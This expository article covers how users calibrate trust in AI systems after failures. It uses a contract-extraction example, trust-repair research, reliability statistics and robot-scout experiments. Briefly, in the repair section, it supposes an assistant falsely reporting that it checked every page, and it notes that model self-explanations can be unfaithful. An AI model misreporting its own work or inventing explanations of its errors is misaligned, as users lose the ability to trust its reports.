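# Explanation, reliability and the recovery of user trust after an AI failure

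## Trust, reliability and explanation after an AI system fails

AI systems that usually work still make mistakes, and after a mistake their users must decide how much to keep relying on them. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied that decision for decades, mostly under the name "trust". They first studied it with autopilots and industrial controllers, and now study it with language models.

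An office worker uses an AI assistant to extract end dates and renewal terms from supplier contracts. The worker checks the first 300 results against the originals, finds no errors, and stops checking. For contract 301, the assistant gives an end date of 31 December. That date appears in the main text, but an amendment after the signature page renews the contract for three years unless the office gives notice by the end of September. Nobody gives notice, so the office owes three more years of fees for a service it no longer wants. When contract 302 comes up, the worker can accept the assistant's result without checking, read the whole contract to check it, use the assistant for only some contracts, or stop using it.

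### Trust and reliance

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system gives a correct or acceptable result under stated conditions. It depends on both the assistant and the contracts it is given. Trust is an attitude the worker holds. Most researchers start from Lee and See's definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (2004) as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose by it. Both conditions hold for contract 302. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Miller and colleagues make risk a precondition of trust, so a person who already knows the answer, or who loses nothing if the system is wrong, is not trusting it.

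Reliance is the worker's behaviour: following the assistant, checking it, overriding it or abandoning it. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude in a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent workers from acting on their intentions, so a worker with forty contracts due by noon may accept results they would check on a quiet day, even though their trust in the assistant has not changed.

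Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong, as the office did with contract 301, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Earlier researchers called them misuse and disuse, following Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Lee and See give an example of each from before language models. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

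Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Besides the overall level of trust, Lee and See consider its resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A worker with poor resolution would trust an assistant that errs on one contract in ten almost as much as one that errs on one contract in a thousand. Lee and See also consider specificity, which is whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A worker whose trust is specific might accept the assistant's end dates for plain contracts but reread every contract that has an amendment.

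Jacovi, Miller and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment. Suppose a model is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, and an explanation then shows that it is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but the user can now anticipate when it will be right. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones. This idea is more useful to the office worker than a general feeling about the assistant, because each decision is about one contract.

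According to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), researchers often use "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably, although trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour.

### Why a rise in trust is not in itself a success

Suppose the worker rates trust in the assistant at 3 out of 7 after the failure, and at 6 after reading a well-written apology. Whether that is an improvement depends on how reliable the assistant is, which the rating doesn't measure. The recovered trust saves hours of needless work if the error on contract 301 was rare and the worker had begun to reread everything, but it exposes the office to the same loss again if the assistant routinely misses amendments. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge as calibrating trust rather than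 maximising it.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. A polished interface, for example, may raise a user's trust without making the system more accurate. They propose measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The part of the trust that changes with the system is warranted. By this standard, an apology that raises the rating to 6 without any change to the assistant has produced unwarranted trust, even if the assistant turns out to deserve a 6. Distrust can likewise be a good result, when a user distrusts a system for a particular job because the system cannot do it.

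All of this assumes that somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that many decisions do not meet that assumption. They argue that calibration needs a known, stable standard of correctness. The end date of a contract provides one. If the worker asks instead whether the office should stay with the supplier at all, nobody can look up the answer, and the assistant's advice may change what the worker wants from a supplier, which changes the standard for judging that advice. Benk and Sokol do not reject calibration for well-defined problems, but they object to researchers applying it more widely. Their objection is reasonable for open-ended advice but does not apply to the contract's end date.

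### Four things called explanation

People use "explanation" for several kinds of statement that a user might see around the time of a failure. These statements differ in subject and timing.

| Kind | Content | Sample sentence for the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Failure explanation | Why an error happened, given after the error | "I processed the main text and skipped the pages after the signatures, so I missed the amendment." |
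| Local explanation | What led to one particular output, right or wrong | "The end date is 31 December because clause 4 sets a term that ends on that day." |
| Capability explanation | What the system does well and where it tends to err | "This assistant is accurate on plain contracts and makes more errors where an amendment changes the terms." |
| Confidence statement | The system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right | "There is a 97 per cent chance that this end date is correct." |

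The local explanation and the confidence statement can appear with contract 301 itself, before anyone knows of a mistake, so they might prevent the loss. A failure explanation comes too late for that, and it helps with contract 302 only if the cause it describes could recur and the worker can recognise the conditions. The capability explanation can be given without waiting for a failure, and it gives the worker something to look for straight away.

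Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, distinguish functional understanding of a system (knowing what it can do) from mechanistic understanding (knowing how it works). Capability explanations serve functional understanding. Local and failure explanations are meant to serve mechanistic understanding, and the user still has to work out from the mechanism what the system will do. Lee and See still give a reason to want more than a performance record. Trust can rest on performance, on process (how the system operates) or on purpose (why its designers built it), and trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. A worker who trusts a system only because it produced 300 correct results has no other basis for trust when result 301 is wrong.

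Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these reasons explanations in the everyday sense, and point out that they support the answer without necessarily revealing how the model produced it. An explanation is faithful if it names the actual causes of the output. The sentence about clause 4 can be useful without being faithful, because the worker can read clause 4. But the sentence about skipped pages is a claim about what happened inside the assistant, so the worker has no page to check it against, and a false version would sound just as plausible.

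### Apologies, denials, promises and notices of change

Explanation is one form of trust repair, which means trying to restore trust after an event that damaged it. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), on human-robot interaction, lists the usual forms as apologies, denials, explanations and promises. An apology expresses remorse and admits fault, openly or by implication, as in "I'm sorry I gave you the wrong end date." A denial rejects the fault and attributes the failure to something or someone else, as in "The date was right for the file I received; someone must have left out the amendment." A promise is about future behavior, as in "From now on I will look for amendments."

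In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) add a form of trust repair that suits software better than people. It is a notice of change, which they call a model update, such as "We have updated the model behind this assistant." They distinguish this notice, which reports a technical improvement, from a promise, which commits the system to behave differently, with an uncertain result. Unlike a promise, the notice also implies that the 300 correct results came from the old version.

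The worker could learn more about contract 302 from some of these responses than from others. An apology alone contains almost no information about it. A denial, if true, contains a good deal, because a missing page is a fault in the office's filing and the remedy is to send complete files. The kind of expectation the failure broke also matters. Esterwood and Robert separate failures of ability from failures of integrity, where the system breaks an expectation of honesty, and from failures of benevolence, where it seems to act with ill will. Missing an amendment is a failure of ability. If the assistant had falsely reported checking all the pages, the worker would have had a second grievance that a better account of amendments would not have answered.

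*AI Apology* (2024) divides trust recovery into limiting the loss of trust as it happens and regaining trust afterwards. The goal in both cases is to have more trust. Neither "repair" nor "recovery" implies that trust should match the system's reliability, so a study that reports successful repair may have shown only that measured trust rose.

### How researchers measure trust

The most common way to measure trust is to ask users about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes rating scales that range from a single question ("How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?") to a 25-item questionnaire on how understandable, competent and reliable a system seems, and on the user's faith in it and attachment to it. The most popular published scale, a 12-item checklist, treats trust and distrust as opposites, but some researchers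 think they are separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. Scales are easy to use and fit almost any task, but users usually fill them in from memory at the end, after their trust may have risen and fallen several times. Many scales also mix questions about attitude with questions about intention, according to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026).

Other measures record behaviour. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the system's advice. It has an obvious weakness, which is that a user who would have given the same answer alone still counts as agreeing. Many experimenters therefore ask for a first answer, then show the advice, then ask for a final answer. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the user goes over to the system's side. Where the answer is a number, Love, Gronau and colleagues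 (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, explain the usual index, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Here A is the user's first estimate, R the system's recommendation and B the user's final estimate. If the worker first estimates the cost of leaving a contract early at 10,000 euros, the assistant estimates 20,000, and the worker settles on 14,000, the weight is 4,000 divided by 10,000, or 0.4. An average of 0.4 over many cases can mislead, because it could come from a worker who always moves 40% of the way to the recommendation, or from one who ignores it in 60% of cases and adopts it fully in the other 40%.

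None of these figures shows whether users were right to follow the advice. To determine that, the experimenter must know the correct answers, and even then the counting is tricky. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) shows this by comparing the definitions in use. The traditional definition is based only on the final decision. A worker who had read contract 301 unaided, missed the amendment, and then seen the assistant give the same wrong date would count as overrelying, though the assistant had changed nothing. A newer approach counts only cases where advice could make a difference. Relative AI reliance is how often a user who starts out wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often a user who starts out right keeps their answer despite incorrect advice.

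Continued use is a third measure, and often the only one available outside the laboratory. An example is whether the worker gives contract 302 to the assistant at all. Kohn and colleagues list related signs: delegating a task the user could do alone, verifying the result, and stepping in to take the task back.

Trust ratings and behaviour can disagree for good reasons. Kohn and colleagues point to workload, which can push busy people into following a system they doubt, and to risk, which can make people rely on themselves without thinking any less of the system. Self-confidence matters too, since a worker who trusts the assistant moderately but has little trust in their own contract reading will follow the assistant. Sometimes people use a system they doubt because they have nobody else to ask, and from outside this looks the same as using it out of trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*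 (2026) quotes a student who thought little of AI's mathematics and used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a 2025 review, recommends measuring trust through both questionnaires and behaviour. Using both still does not settle whether a user's trust suits the system and the task. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that a trust score, high or low, cannot establish good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether the user's action matches the risk of the task.

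### Three questions

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues write that trust can be warranted by a reasoning process that the user can follow and finds sound, or by a record of results on cases like those to come. The worker has a record of 300 successes and one failure, but this only loosely limits how high the assistant's error rate could be. If few of those contracts had amendments, the record is also weak evidence of how the assistant will handle the next one that does.

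An explanation after a failure might help the worker tell risky contracts from safe ones. It might also raise the worker's trust in the AI on all contracts because it sounds candid, or lower it on all of them because it reveals a weakness the worker had never considered. Only the first effect is calibration, and a single trust rating cannot distinguish it from the other two.

Explanations could plausibly become either more or less valuable as a system becomes more reliable. A worker whose assistant errs on one contract in five soon learns its habits from experience. If the assistant errs on only one in a thousand, experience teaches the worker almost nothing about where the errors lie, and an explanation may be the only way to find out. But there are also fewer errors for an explanation to prevent, and a worker who has read 999 explanations of correct results may not read the next one closely.

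## What a user can infer from a track record, a failure and an explanation

### What a clean record can show

The office worker in the contract example checked 300 results and found no errors. Suppose the assistant errs on a share p of contracts, and each contract is an independent draw from the same mix. The chance of n correct results in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take the value of p at which that chance falls to 5% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

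(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 uses without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so the record supports a claim of 99% reliability. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes 3,000 uses without a failure, and 99.99% takes 30,000.

The assistant may be far better than the bound, but the worker can't tell that from the record. An assistant that errs once in 1,000 contracts has a 74% chance of getting through 300 without an error, and one that errs once in 10,000 has a 97% chance. Three hundred clean results therefore barely help the worker tell the two apart.

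Engineers faced the same problem with software in aircraft and industrial plants. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a program that has run for some time without failing. For an observer who started with no view about its reliability, there is a 50:50 chance that the first failure will come within a further period of the same length. For the office, that means roughly even odds of an error in the next 300 contracts. An often quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show a median time to failure of a billion hours by testing alone, engineers would have to run the software for a billion hours without a failure, which is more than 100,000 years on one machine.

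Other evidence can help, such as the developer's record with similar products or a proof that the design has certain properties, but Littlewood and Strigini think it helps only modestly. In one of their examples, an observer wants to show that a system's median time to failure is a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. The observer has to believe the million-hour figure almost from the start.

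Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from about 6,400 to 74,400. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and programmers remove them, leaving the ones that testers and users are least likely to meet. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

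The 3/n bound is also too low for many real records, because it assumes that somebody would have noticed any error. If the worker notices only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n, and contracts that the worker accepts unread add almost no evidence. The uses must also be independent, and 300 contracts on one supplier's template are closer to one test than to 300.

### What one failure changes

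An upper bound is not a best guess. To get one, a user can start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the first use. The estimated chance that the next use fails is then:

(failures + 1) / (uses + 2)

Suppose the worker has checked the assistant's work on 500 contracts rather than 300 and found no errors. The estimated risk of error is then 1/502, or 0.20%. If the assistant gets contract 501 wrong, the estimate roughly doubles to 2/503, or 0.40%, but the worker should still expect the assistant to be right more than 99 times in 100. The error therefore justifies some drop in trust, but not a collapse, unless the worker has another reason to think something is wrong.

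How much the estimate moves depends on the prior. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high failure rates, and under it the failure triples the estimate, from 0.10% to 0.30%. Outside evidence matters much more. If the maker has published a test with 100 errors in 100,000 similar contracts, adding the worker's 501 uses moves the estimate only from 0.1010% to 0.1015%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one error in 501 uses was already 39%, so the failure is unsurprising.

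Now suppose the worker learns that the assistant failed because it skips pages after the signatures, so it can miss an amendment. Ten of the 501 contracts had amendments, including the one the assistant got wrong. The worker can apply the same formula separately to contracts with and without amendments.

| What the worker knows | Uses | Failures | Estimated risk for the next use |
|---|---|---|---|
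| Clean record | 500 | 0 | 0.20% |
| One failure, no explanation | 501 | 1 | 0.40% |
| True explanation, contract with an amendment | 10 | 1 | 16.7% |
| True explanation, contract without one | 491 | 0 | 0.20% |

The explanation lets the worker sort the existing results into two groups whose estimated risks differ by a factor of about 80. This gives the worker's trust what Lee and See call resolution. Sorting also raises the implied overall risk slightly, from 0.40% to 0.53%, because each group gets its own uniform prior. The 16.7% estimate is rough because it comes from only ten contracts.

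For contracts without amendments, the estimate goes back to 0.20%. Lowering it further would take more uses without a failure, because an account of one failure, even a true and complete one, can't show that the assistant has no other weaknesses.

The worker must also be able to recognise the risky group in advance. An explanation such as "the model gave too little weight to the relevant passage" does not make this possible, even if it is true. An explanation that identifies a very broad group is nearly as unhelpful. If the explanation were that the assistant struggles with long contracts, and 200 of the 501 were long, the estimates would be 0.99% for long contracts and 0.33% for the rest.

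### When the explanation is false

Suppose the amendment did not cause the error. Contract 501 was also poorly scanned, the assistant misread a blurred line, and the real risk lies in the ten poorly scanned contracts. The worker now rereads every contract with an amendment but accepts poorly scanned contracts without one, believing the risk of error is 0.20% when it is 16.7%. Before the explanation, the worker at least knew that the error could have had any cause.

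A language model's false explanation of its own error can sound as plausible as a true one, but the worker can test the explanation. Nine earlier contracts had amendments, and the assistant got all nine right. If even one of those amendments changed the end date, the assistant must have read it, so the explanation that it skips the pages after the signatures can't be true in general. If none of them changed the date, the nine successes are no evidence against the explanation. The worker could also submit a clean scan of contract 501 and check whether the assistant gets the date right.

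*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, by the philosopher Juan Durán (2025), distinguishes random errors from systematic ones and proposes a simpler test, which is to run the same case at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test is easy to run on a contract, but it is more informative when the second run fails too. A repeated error shows that something about the contract causes the assistant to fail, but not what. A correct second answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because an assistant that misses one amendment in six will usually get the same contract right on the next try.

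### What an explanation is worth

To put a value on an explanation, suppose that an uncaught error costs 100 euros and that a check costs 2 euros and always catches the error. The explanation marks certain cases as risky. Half of these cases are errors, and there are no errors among the unmarked cases.

The first example is an assistant that errs on 10% of uses. Without an explanation, leaving results unchecked costs the user an average of 10 euros per use, so it is cheaper to check every result for 2 euros. With the explanation, the user checks only the marked 20% of cases, which costs an average of 0.40 euros per use and saves 1.60 euros compared with checking everything.

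At an error rate of 0.1%, unchecked results cost an average of 0.10 euros per use. Checking every result would cost twenty times as much, so a sensible user checks nothing and accepts an occasional loss. The explanation now marks 0.2% of cases. Checking only those cases costs an average of 0.004 euros per use and prevents every loss, which saves the user 0.096 euros per use.

The last column of the table subtracts 0.20 euros for the time it takes to read an explanation on every use.

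| Error rate | Best policy without explanation | Cost per use without | Cost per use with | Saving per use | Saving per failure | Saving per use after reading cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check everything | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 16 | 1.40 |
| 2% | Either | 2.00 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 96 | 1.72 |
| 1% | Check nothing | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 96 | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | Check nothing | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.096 | 96 | −0.104 |

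As a system becomes more reliable, explanations save more per failure but eventually less per use. Users of the unreliable assistant would have caught every error anyway, so the explanation only saves them checks. The saving per failure rises from 16 to 96 euros with the reliable assistant because its users would have caught no errors, and the explanation prevents the resulting losses. The saving per use is highest at a failure rate of 2%, where checking everything and checking nothing cost the same and the user gains most from knowing which cases to check.

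When the cost of reading is included, the explanation is worth having at an error rate of 10% but not at 0.1%, and the break-even point is about 0.21%. These figures apply when the user has to read an explanation with every output, as with a local explanation. A user can read a capability explanation just once. At an error rate of 0.1%, a single reading that costs 0.20 euros recovers its cost by the third use, provided that the user can then spot the risky cases at almost no cost. An amendment is easy to spot, but looking for a subtle ambiguity in clause 4 might take as long as the check.

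These figures are illustrative and assume that the explanation is true and covers every error, that the user knows the error rate, and that only average costs matter. A small office that one bad contract could ruin would pay more for protection than the average cost would justify. The figures also assume that checks never fail, which is optimistic, especially if a second AI system does the checking. Littlewood and Strigini note that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. A second assistant may likewise miss an amendment that the first one missed.

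An incomplete explanation loses more of its value at the higher error rate. Suppose the marked cases contain only 80% of the errors. For the assistant that errs on 10% of uses, the unmarked cases still go wrong 2.5% of the time, which is often enough to justify checking them all, so the explanation saves nothing. For the assistant that errs on 0.1% of uses, the explanation still saves 0.076 euros, down from 0.096.

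The same pattern holds if the explanation is false and the marked cases are no riskier than the others. A user of the unreliable assistant who checks only the marked cases then pays 8.40 euros per use, compared with 2 euros for checking everything, and should be at least 80% sure that the explanation is true before relying on it. A user of the reliable assistant who acts on a false explanation loses less than half a cent per use, so a 4% chance that it is true is enough to justify the extra checks. Acting on a doubtful explanation is therefore much riskier when it leads the user to check fewer cases than when it leads them to check more.

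### The case for trusting the record alone

Some philosophers think a proven record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, you can know there is a cup on the table without knowing how your visual system works. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people already take this view of machine learning implicitly, which would explain why opaque systems are so widely adopted.

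Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version for medical AI called computational reliabilism. In their example, a system calculates chemotherapy doses by a method that no human can follow. Medical staff are justified in believing its results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

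- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, to learn whether a result is only an artefact of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Only the third of these is a track record in the office worker's sense, so computational reliabilism requires much more than 300 error-free results. The user of a finished product may have no access to the rest.

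Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. If a second program explains the first with a heat map or a decision tree, the user has to believe that the explanation represents what the first program did. The second program may be just as opaque, so the problem remains. They would still count transparency as one sign of reliability among others, but they don't think it is sufficient justification by itself.

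In medicine, a patient can do better with a treatment that works for unknown reasons than with one that has a convincing explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and patients were right to take it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they had a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

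The argument about opaque explanations is strong against anyone who accepts an explanation because it looks right. It is weaker against the worker who treats "it misses amendments" as a prediction, because that worker can test the explanation without knowing how the assistant, or its maker, arrived at it. The worker can keep count of whether errors cluster in contracts with amendments, which gives the explanation its own track record.

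### Objections from changed conditions

A track record shows how a system performed under the conditions in which it was used. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software, noting that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others and that engineers had no method for predicting reliability in one environment from tests in another.

The guidance software of the European rocket Ariane 5 included modules from Ariane 4, where they had worked properly. The new rocket had different flight dynamics, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program reserved for it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán uses this case to discuss the philosopher Paul Humphreys's objection that one sufficiently serious error can be reason to stop calling a system reliable, even if it hardly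 changes the frequency of correct results. Durán's other examples include face recognition during the COVID-19 pandemic, when systems with good records had to identify people in surgical masks.

Durán replies to Humphreys that users can put a random error down to bad luck and keep their assessment, but should make it conditional if the error was systematic. The system would then count as reliable for uncovered faces but not for masked ones. This answer is sensible, but it is incompatible with the idea that the record is enough. To limit their trust to uncovered faces, users have to know that masks were the problem, which is effectively a failure explanation.

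Durán (2026) goes further in *Beyond Transparency*, writing that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a propensity to give true results across an appropriate range of cases. He discusses a neural network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy. He argues that this accuracy did not justify believing its results, because the system involved no concept or theory of criminality.

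The appropriate range is not obvious. Buijsman asks whether an AI system's reliability should cover merely possible cases as well as actual ones, or only a much smaller set. When the office worker has a contract with an amendment, the relevant risk is 0.40% if the range is all contracts and 16.7% if it is only contracts with amendments. Both figures come from the same 501 results, and the worker can't tell from the record alone which one to use.

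The difference matters when the mix of cases changes. Amendments appeared in 2% of the worker's contracts. Suppose the office takes over another department's suppliers and the share rises to 20%. The expected error rate is then about 3.5%, which is nearly nine times the 0.40% in the undivided record and above the 2% at which checking everything becomes worthwhile. A worker with the explanation can work this out before the new contracts arrive, while a worker with only the record will find out after errors occur.

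Sometimes the failure is the first sign that conditions have changed. Suppose the worker thinks there is a 1% chance that something has recently gone wrong, such as a faulty update, and that the error rate would then be 10% instead of 0.2%, or fifty times as high. After one failure, the chance that something has changed rises to about 34%, and the estimated risk for the next contract is 3.5%. The starting figures are guesses, but they show how a single error can justify a much larger loss of confidence than the rise from 0.20% to 0.40%, which assumed that conditions stayed the same.

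The worker can check for such a change without an explanation. If the change would make one result in ten wrong, and the worker checks the next 20 contracts and finds them all correct, the chance that something has changed falls from 34% to 6%. After 30 correct contracts, it is about 2%. Checking everything for a short period is therefore a reasonable response to an unexplained failure. But this won't reveal a change that affects only a rare kind of contract, and there is no good substitute for an explanation in that case.

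### Who can supply the missing evidence

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, criticise computational reliabilism for not saying how much reliability is enough, and argue that the threshold should rise with the stakes. It also rises with the stakes in the cost example. If an error costs 100 euros and a check costs 2, skipping checks makes sense only below an error rate of 2%, and 150 clean uses are enough to support that. If an error costs 10,000 euros, the rate has to be below 0.02%, and the user would need 15,000 clean uses.

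Few individual users will ever check 15,000 results. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most people have to rely on certifiers, independent institutions that test systems against accepted standards. Certifiers can pool far more cases than one office can, though their results apply to the office only if their test cases resemble its contracts. Schmidt and Blatt add that certifiers need some information about a system's design, since without it they have little idea what kinds of error to look for. Here they draw on Ramón Alvarado, another critic of the theory, who argues in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) that a system's reliability cannot be judged without considering its internal features. He names opacity about errors as a separate challenge.

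Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to the person and the system together. They describe a rescue robot that draws radiation maps for the police. Its designers built the map to show radiation from solid objects, so it may miss contamination in other forms, as might occur in a laboratory. An officer who knows this will draw different conclusions from a map that shows no radiation than one who doesn't, and only the first has a reliable way of forming beliefs about where it is safe to walk. An officer can learn about this limit from one sentence on what the map leaves out, without an account of the robot's internal calculations, but could not learn about it from any number of successful missions among solid sources.

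Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief about a result doesn't settle what to do with it. Two doctors can both accept a reliable system's prediction that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action, and still see reasons for fear. The gap is narrower for the office worker, because the consequences of a wrong end date are fairly clear.

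A repair also changes the conditions behind the track record. Suppose the maker announces that the assistant now reads amendments. If the fix works and has no side effects, the 16.7% risk is gone and the rest of the record still applies. But the worker can't see whether the update introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a system. They think only a long run without a failure can justify confidence in a fix. Unless the worker assumes that the old results carry over, they will need another 300 checked contracts to support a claim of 99% reliability for the new version.

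## Experiments that vary both reliability and explanation

The calculations for the contract example show how a careful user could treat an explanation as evidence. To find out whether people do this, experimenters have to compare participants who get explanations with participants who don't, for both a reliable system and an unreliable one. If explanations calibrate trust, they should help participants catch more of the unreliable system's errors and still follow the reliable system, whereas if they merely reassure people, trust should rise for both systems alike. An experiment with only one level of reliability can't distinguish these effects, because either could raise trust.

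### A reason given in advance

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decide with the help of an automated aid whether each slide showed a camouflaged soldier. The students first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

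Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more than the other students did. With a good aid this was an improvement, because seeing its errors had made the other students too suspicious. But the explanation also raised trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted", so it led some students to depend on a poor aid.

This was a capability explanation, but it differed from the useful kind in the contract example. Wang, Pynadath and Hill compare it to an excuse in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016). They point out that the students received it before they started work, and that it was not designed to help them judge when to trust the aid's recommendations.

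It was reasonable for the students to regain some trust. A person who sees a machine make a strange mistake may suspect that it is broken, and a sensible reason for the mistake makes that less likely. But a person can't learn from that reason how often errors happen, which is what separates a good aid from a poor one. An office worker who learns only that "unusual wording can confuse the assistant" still doesn't know whether it errs on one contract in a thousand or one in five.

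### A robot scout that explains each recommendation

Wang and colleagues gave explanations a better chance to help. They paid people online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to search a simulated foreign town with a robot. Each person played three missions of eight buildings. The robot scanned a building and reported it as safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before entering. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the game, and the team had to search the whole town again. Participants therefore found out quickly whether the robot had been right.

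One robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it reported some dangerous buildings as safe, but never safe buildings as dangerous. Its recommendations were wrong for 16.7% of buildings, or about four in 24.

Each robot came in three versions. One gave only its recommendation. Another added a confidence statement, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment." The third added a local explanation, which listed what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

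Both additions could warn users that a report might be wrong. The software updated its probability for each danger after every sensor reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of gunmen in a building and the software treats the camera as 95% accurate. The camera detects nobody, which lowers the probability of gunmen to 5%. The microphone then picks up a conversation. If hostile talk is four times as likely when gunmen are present, hearing it raises the probability to 17%, while friendly talk lowers it to about 1%. The robot reports "safe" either way, but with 83% confidence after hostile talk and 99% after friendly talk. When the camera has missed someone, the microphone reading will often contradict it, so the robot's wrong reports tend to come with lower confidence.

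A participant can act on that difference. If restarting would take ten minutes and putting on the gear takes one, wearing the gear saves time on average whenever the risk exceeds 10%, so the participant should wear it at 83% confidence and skip it at 99%. The sensor readings provide the same information, since a camera that detects nothing and an unfriendly conversation are a reason for caution whatever the robot recommends.

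Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 people in groups of 18 to 31. They measured trust by surveying participants after each mission and averaging their ratings of the robot's ability.

| Robot | Message | Trust (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | Recommendation only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty camera | With confidence statement | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
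| Faulty camera | With sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right | Recommendation only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| Always right | With confidence statement | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right | With sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

Both additions significantly raised trust, correct decisions and completed missions when the robot had a faulty camera, but neither significantly affected anything Wang and colleagues measured when the robot was always right.

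### Fewer mistakes in both directions

Someone who simply obeyed the faulty robot would have been right at 83.3% of buildings. Participants who got only its recommendations did worse than that, at 71.9%, and participants with either explanation did better. The published averages make it possible to estimate why. A participant makes a correct decision by following a right recommendation or overriding a wrong one. If F is the share of recommendations followed, C the share of correct decisions and E the robot's error rate, then

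share of all decisions that follow a wrong recommendation = (F − C + E) / 2

Dividing this by E gives the share of the robot's wrong recommendations that participants followed. For right recommendations, the share is (F + C − E) / 2, divided by 1 − E.

| Message from the faulty robot | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 78% | 57% |
| With confidence statement | 96% | 28% |
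| With sensor readings | 91% | 34% |

By this estimate, the confidence statement cut underreliance from 22% to 4% of correct recommendations and halved overreliance. This change in behaviour is much stronger evidence of calibration than a trust rating. The estimate is rough because it assumes the robot's error rate was 16.7% in every group, but teams that restarted a town may have met some buildings more often than others.

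The explanations did not significantly change how often participants followed the faulty robot overall, because participants followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and the two changes partly cancelled out. An experimenter who had recorded only overall agreement would have missed this improvement and concluded that explanations made no difference to reliance.

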